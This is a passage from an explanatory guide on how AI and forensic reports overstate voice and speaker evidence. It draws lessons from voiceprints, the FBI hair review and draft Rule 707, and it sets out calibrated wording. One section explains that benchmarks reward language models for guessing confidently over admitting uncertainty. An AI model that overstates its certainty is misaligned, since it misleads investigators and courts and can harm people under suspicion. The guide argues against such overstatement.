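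Withholding the transcript at first comes closest to what Fraser's experiments did. Every listener heard the recording without a transcript first, and many still accepted a wrong phrase afterwards. The experiments had no group that saw the transcript from the start, so they cannot show how much protection the first listening gave. The first listening did, however, establish that nobody heard "I shot the prick" unprompted, and a court that knew this would have good reason to distrust anyone who heard it later. The system should therefore keep the investigator's first answer in the file, whatever the investigator decides after reading the transcript.

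Nobody can do this for every word in thousands of calls. For most of them, it is enough to mark unclear passages as unintelligible and link to the audio. When a phrase could affect someone's liberty, the software should process the recording without details of the case, and someone who does not know those details should listen before anyone reads the text. The report should then give what that person heard, the rival readings and how strongly the sound supports each. Even what a listener hears unprompted is not proof. A quarter of Fraser's listeners typed "bank account" with no suggestion, but Fraser concluded that nobody knows what the speaker said in that part of the recording.

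## Writing a report that does not overstate

A report overstates its findings when it claims more than the evidence and the tested accuracy of the method support. A transcript does this when it gives "fight" as the only reading of an unclear word. A report on who was speaking can do so with one verb, such as "confirmed". Forensic examiners overstated their findings for decades, and AI developers can learn from how it happened.

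### Voiceprints

A 1962 article introduced the spectrogram method of identifying speakers under the name "voiceprint", which suggested that voices are as stable as fingerprints. According to OSAC, nobody had proved that. The article reported that examiners could pick out a target voice with 99% accuracy, even from a dozen speakers. The examiners were high-school students with a week's training. They saw pictures of the speech but did not hear it, and they had to choose a speaker even when they were unsure. In a real case, the caller may not be among the people whose voices the police have recorded.

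Oscar Tosi, an academic linguist, later ran a more rigorous study and found 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations under laboratory conditions. If those rates applied to a single pair of recordings, an identification would be 87 ÷ 6 = 14.5 times as probable when the same person spoke in both recordings as when different people did. That is useful evidence, but in the island example it would give only a 13% probability that the suspect made the call.

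In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the method. The National Research Council's *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification* (1979) concluded, according to OSAC's summary, that in many practical situations there was no adequate scientific basis for estimating its reliability. Errors also increased as the tests became more like real cases, with more noise and recordings made under different conditions. So even an examiner who quoted Tosi's error rates honestly could have overstated the evidence from a noisy phone call.

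Morrison and Thompson describe how the FBI stopped using spectrograms in court after the 1979 report but kept using them in investigations until 2011. Courts were slower to give them up. In the published rulings from 1967 to 1999, judges admitted this kind of voice evidence 22 times and excluded it 15 times. In *United States v Angleton* (2003), a federal judge excluded it after an extensive hearing, partly because its error rates were unknown and varied widely with the conditions. Morrison and Thompson found no later reported case in which the method survived a similar challenge.

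The FBI's continued use of spectrograms in investigations is relevant to prison alerts. A method too unreliable for court can influence investigations for another 30 years because no judge examines it there.

### The FBI's review of hair comparisons

Until about 2000, FBI examiners routinely compared hairs under a microscope without testing their DNA. Between 2009 and 2012, DNA evidence helped exonerate three men whose convictions had rested partly on testimony about such comparisons. The FBI and the US Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

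The four organisations announced their first results in a joint statement, *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (Innocence Project, 2015). By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. Examiners had testified against the defendant in 268 trials and made erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed.

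The joint statement also reports that 26 of 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or laboratory reports. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* gives 26 of 27, but it cites a press release with 28 in the title, so 27 is probably a slip.

These interim figures count trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence, not wrong matches. A hair may have come from the defendant even if the examiner was wrong to say it could have come from nobody else. The 268 trials also leave out comparisons that cleared a suspect. Still, according to the Innocence Project, faulty hair evidence played a part in 74 of the 329 convictions that DNA evidence had overturned by then.

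The FBI also taught some of the same flawed language to several hundred state and local examiners. A software developer can spread a bad phrase much faster by putting "speaker confirmed" in a report template.

### Four kinds of overstatement

The hair review sorted the errors into three types. Examiners claimed that a hair came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else, or gave the match a statistical weight, as Wisconsin Watch (2017) explains. They also cited the number of hairs or cases they had handled as if it showed that the match was right. A different error, which any expert can make, is to move from the source of the evidence to the defendant's guilt. These invented examples show how the same errors could appear in an AI system's report:

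| Overstatement | Human examiner | AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming certainty | "This hair came from the defendant and nobody else" | "Speaker confirmed" |
| Claiming no error rate | "I have compared thousands of hairs and never made a mistake" | "Proven on a billion calls" |
| Inventing a frequency | "Only one person in 5,000 has hair like this" | "Fewer than 1% of men have a voice like this" |
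| Moving from source to guilt | "The hair shows that he took part in the robbery" | "The prisoner arranged a drug delivery" |

Years of experience and a large number of cases are poor evidence of accuracy, because in most cases no one learns the right answer. An examiner who says they have "never made a mistake" may have made some without finding out. A company that has processed a billion calls knows how accurate its software is only if someone has checked a sample of the results against known speakers.

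An invented frequency is harder to notice because it looks like data. NACDL's article quotes a 2009 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which found no accepted statistics on how common particular hair features are and no standard for how many features had to agree before an examiner could declare a match. An examiner who gave a figure therefore had no proper source for it. A language model can just as easily call a voice rare without any survey of voices. A developer can prevent this by allowing only figures that come from the tested comparison software.

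Even when a comparison is sound, a reader may wrongly infer guilt from the source of the evidence. A suspect's hair may have reached the crime scene on someone else's coat. The man whose voice is on a recording may have been joking or reading a message someone else wrote.

### Rules on wording and their effects

One remedy is to ban the worst phrases. Since 2018 the US Justice Department has published "uniform language" for its forensic examiners. Its fingerprint rules forbid examiners to claim that a print came from one person to the exclusion of all others, or that the method has a zero error rate. Examiners may not cite the number of comparisons they have done as a direct measure of their accuracy either, though they may still report a "source identification".

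The ban therefore removes some false claims but leaves readers with much the same conclusion. Busey and Klutzke's participants gave even the single word "Identification" a great deal of weight. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, tested cautious wording more directly. Most of the milder descriptions of a match between a bullet and a gun led to about as many guilty verdicts as the traditional wording. Only the statement that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun led to fewer.

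Developers can enforce a ban on words such as "confirmed" more easily than a laboratory can, because software can search every report before anyone reads it. But a language model that avoids every banned word may still write "there is little room for doubt". It is safer for people to write the main sentences in advance and let the software fill in only the tested figures.

Courts can also exclude overstated evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that the rule was amended in 2023 because some judges had left questions about an expert's reliability to the jury. The party offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. One requirement is that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the case, so a judge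 can exclude a conclusion that goes further than the method supports. In its note on the amendment, the committee also tells forensic experts not to claim 100% certainty if their method is subjective. Nobody seems to have done an audit like the hair review to check whether testimony has improved since.

### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert, for example through a police officer who ran a face recognition program but does not know how it works. According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a new rule for such cases, Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting. The published version would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert.

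Some public commenters thought it was too soon for a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI output without experts. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system or whether good test results could be enough.

The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but did not send it forward. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produces reliable output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances sufficiently like the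 case. Forensic scientists ask the same questions about voice comparison systems. Judges would also consider whether independent evaluators have had access to the system and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

No version of Rule 707 is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to consult experts on the new draft in the autumn, and met in Boston on 15 October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

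Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes another proposal for closing the gap, by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could still admit some AI output, since hearsay law already has ways to decide which statements to admit. The committee doubts that the present hearsay rule helps, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

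Either approach would protect people only in court. An investigator could still suspend a prisoner's phone access because of an alert that no judge will see. The developer's wording therefore matters more outside court.

### Why AI systems tend to sound confident

AI developers often test their models in a way that encourages overstatement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has only a 25% chance of naming the right speaker, guessing scores 0.25 points on average and declining to answer scores zero, so a developer who wants a high score will train the model to guess. The 1962 voiceprint test also had no "not sure" option.

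When OpenAI announced the paper, it gave an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before answering, and then penalising mistakes accordingly. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses:

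penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 25% chance of being right would average 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points by guessing, so it should decline. A model with a 90% chance would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

This scoring discourages bad guesses, but it does not require a model to state an accurate percentage when it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) worked on that problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They found that training a model with rewards for correct answers alone made its calibration worse. Under such rewards, a right answer earns just as much with "99% sure" as with "60% sure", and a wrong answer costs nothing extra. They changed the reward to:

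reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

The new reward subtracts the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and its correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.39 points if it always states 99%, but 0.24 if it always states 60%. In experiments on written questions, the reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. A developer would still have to test whether the method works on sound.

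Customers can also push developers toward overstatement. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants were less willing to use a system that often hedged in the first person. A company that adjusts its product to please users may therefore remove warnings those users need.

### When caution hides the evidence

Attaching the same warning to every result, such as "AI can make mistakes, so do not rely on this output", does not help the reader tell a likelihood ratio of 1 from a ratio of 3,000. It mainly protects the system's developer, who can point to the warning if something goes wrong.

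Vague caution can also hurt the person under suspicion. Suppose a prison is about to punish a PIN's owner for a threatening call. A well-tested comparison gives a ratio of 2,000 in favour of another prisoner having made the call, but the report reads "the caller may be someone else, although no firm conclusion is possible". This wording hides strong evidence that could clear the owner. Mock jurors tended to give large ratios too little weight even when experts stated them plainly, and some took weak wording as evidence for the other side.

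A general warning could help jurors who trust computers too much. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. But jurors would not learn from this warning how reliable a particular system is, and they might discount a good system as much as a bad one.

A warning is more useful if it applies to the recording in question and could affect what the reader does. One example is "The caller whispers for four of the 18 seconds, and the test did not include whispering." Printing an untested ratio encourages readers to use it, even if the report warns them not to rely on it.

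### Correcting a report on a disputed voice

Suppose the police in the earlier voicemail example use software instead of an expert. A detective's summary reads, "The AI confirmed with 97% confidence that the speaker is the suspect."

The report should not use the word "confirmed," because it suggests that the software verified something already established. The police suspected this man before they ran the comparison, and the software may not have compared the voicemail with anyone else's voice. Without that word, the sentence might read, "The software gives a 97% probability that the suspect left the voicemail."

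The detective needs to find out how the software calculated the 97%. Its documentation shows that the software assumed even prior odds, so the 97% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 30. If the software had assumed odds of 3 to 1 that the suspect was the speaker, the 97% would correspond to a ratio of only about 10. The detective should also check that someone has tested the software on similar recordings. If nobody has, the summary should not give a figure.

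The software used comparison recordings of men with the suspect's accent, so the correct sentence is "The voice evidence is about 30 times more probable if the suspect left the voicemail than if another man with the same accent did." Ending the sentence at "left the voicemail" would omit the alternative.

A full report would add the test conditions and the limits of the result. All the details in this example are invented:

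> The laboratory compared the voicemail with the suspect's police interview to assess whether the suspect or another man with the same regional accent left it. The voice evidence is about 30 times more probable if the suspect left the voicemail than if another man with that accent did, which is "moderate support" on the European scale in the appendix. Repeating the calculation with different samples of test speakers gave figures from 10 to 90. The laboratory tested this version of the software on recordings of 150 men with the same accent, whose voices the developer had not used in training. Each test compared a short mobile-phone message, recorded near traffic, with a longer interview in a small room. The appendix gives the full results. The main reasons for doubt are that the voicemail contains only 14 seconds of usable speech and that the test did not include the suspect's close relatives,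 who may sound more like him than other men do. The laboratory left out another four seconds of whispering because the test did not cover whispered speech. The probability that the suspect left the voicemail also depends on the other evidence, so this result alone does not mean that the probability is 97%. If 100 other men were each as likely as the suspect to have left it, the voice evidence would raise the probability for the suspect to about 23%. If there were only one other equally likely man, it would raise it to about 97%. An alibi would make it less likely that the suspect was the caller, but would not change the figure of 30. The result assumes that the voicemail is a genuine recording of a person speaking, and it does not show what the caller meant or whether he committed a crime. The laboratory should repeat the comparison if the police find a longer or clearer recording, or if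 a relative of the suspect might have left the voicemail.

The last sentence matters because a good clone of the suspect's voice could also produce a high ratio. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a product director at Meta told the committee's October meeting that people can't tell media made by recent models from the real thing. In a survey early in 2026, only 15 of the 931 US federal judges who responded said that someone had challenged a recording or image before them as a deepfake. Voice comparison cannot settle such a challenge, so investigators should keep the original file and a record of who has handled it.

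If the detective has room for only one sentence in the case summary, it should be the one that gives the ratio and both propositions, with a link to the full report. Nobody has tested this report on readers, and the experiments with mock jurors suggest that many would still misjudge the figure of 30. But a defence lawyer or another expert could at least see what the figure is based on and challenge it.

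### When a second system agrees

The detective might run the recordings through another company's software, which also gives a ratio of 30. Multiplying the two to report a ratio of 900 would be right only if the systems' results were independent once we know whether the speaker is the same. They are unlikely to be, because both systems analyse the same few seconds of speech with the same noise. If an innocent man happens to sound like the caller on that recording, both systems may give a misleadingly high ratio. The systems may also share training data.

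An example with simple yes-or-no answers shows how much this matters. Each system declares a match for 90% of same-speaker pairs and 3% of different-speaker pairs, so a match from either has a ratio of 30. Suppose that when the first system matches a same-speaker pair, the second also matches it 95% of the time. When the first wrongly matches two different speakers, the second makes the same mistake 60% of the time. The ratio for a match from both is then:

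(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.03 × 0.60) = 0.855 ÷ 0.018 = 47.5

The second match raises the ratio from 30 to 47.5, not to 900. In the island example, a ratio of 900 would give a 90% probability that the suspect made the call, while 47.5 gives about 32%.

To combine two systems properly, a developer can run both on the same pairs of recordings, whose speakers are known, and fit one statistical model to the two sets of scores. The model can then account for how often the systems make the same mistakes. The developer should test the combination on recordings from other speakers before anyone uses it in a case.

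The same caution applies when an expert and a program analyse the same recording. In *United States v Ahmed* (2015), the prosecution's expert listened to the voices, measured their acoustic features and used an automatic system. Morrison and Thompson note that the court never ruled on this evidence because the case ended in a plea deal. If nobody has tested a combination of methods, the report should give each result separately and explain that they rely on the same recordings. It should include any conflicting results, since running several systems and reporting only the highest ratio would also overstate the evidence.
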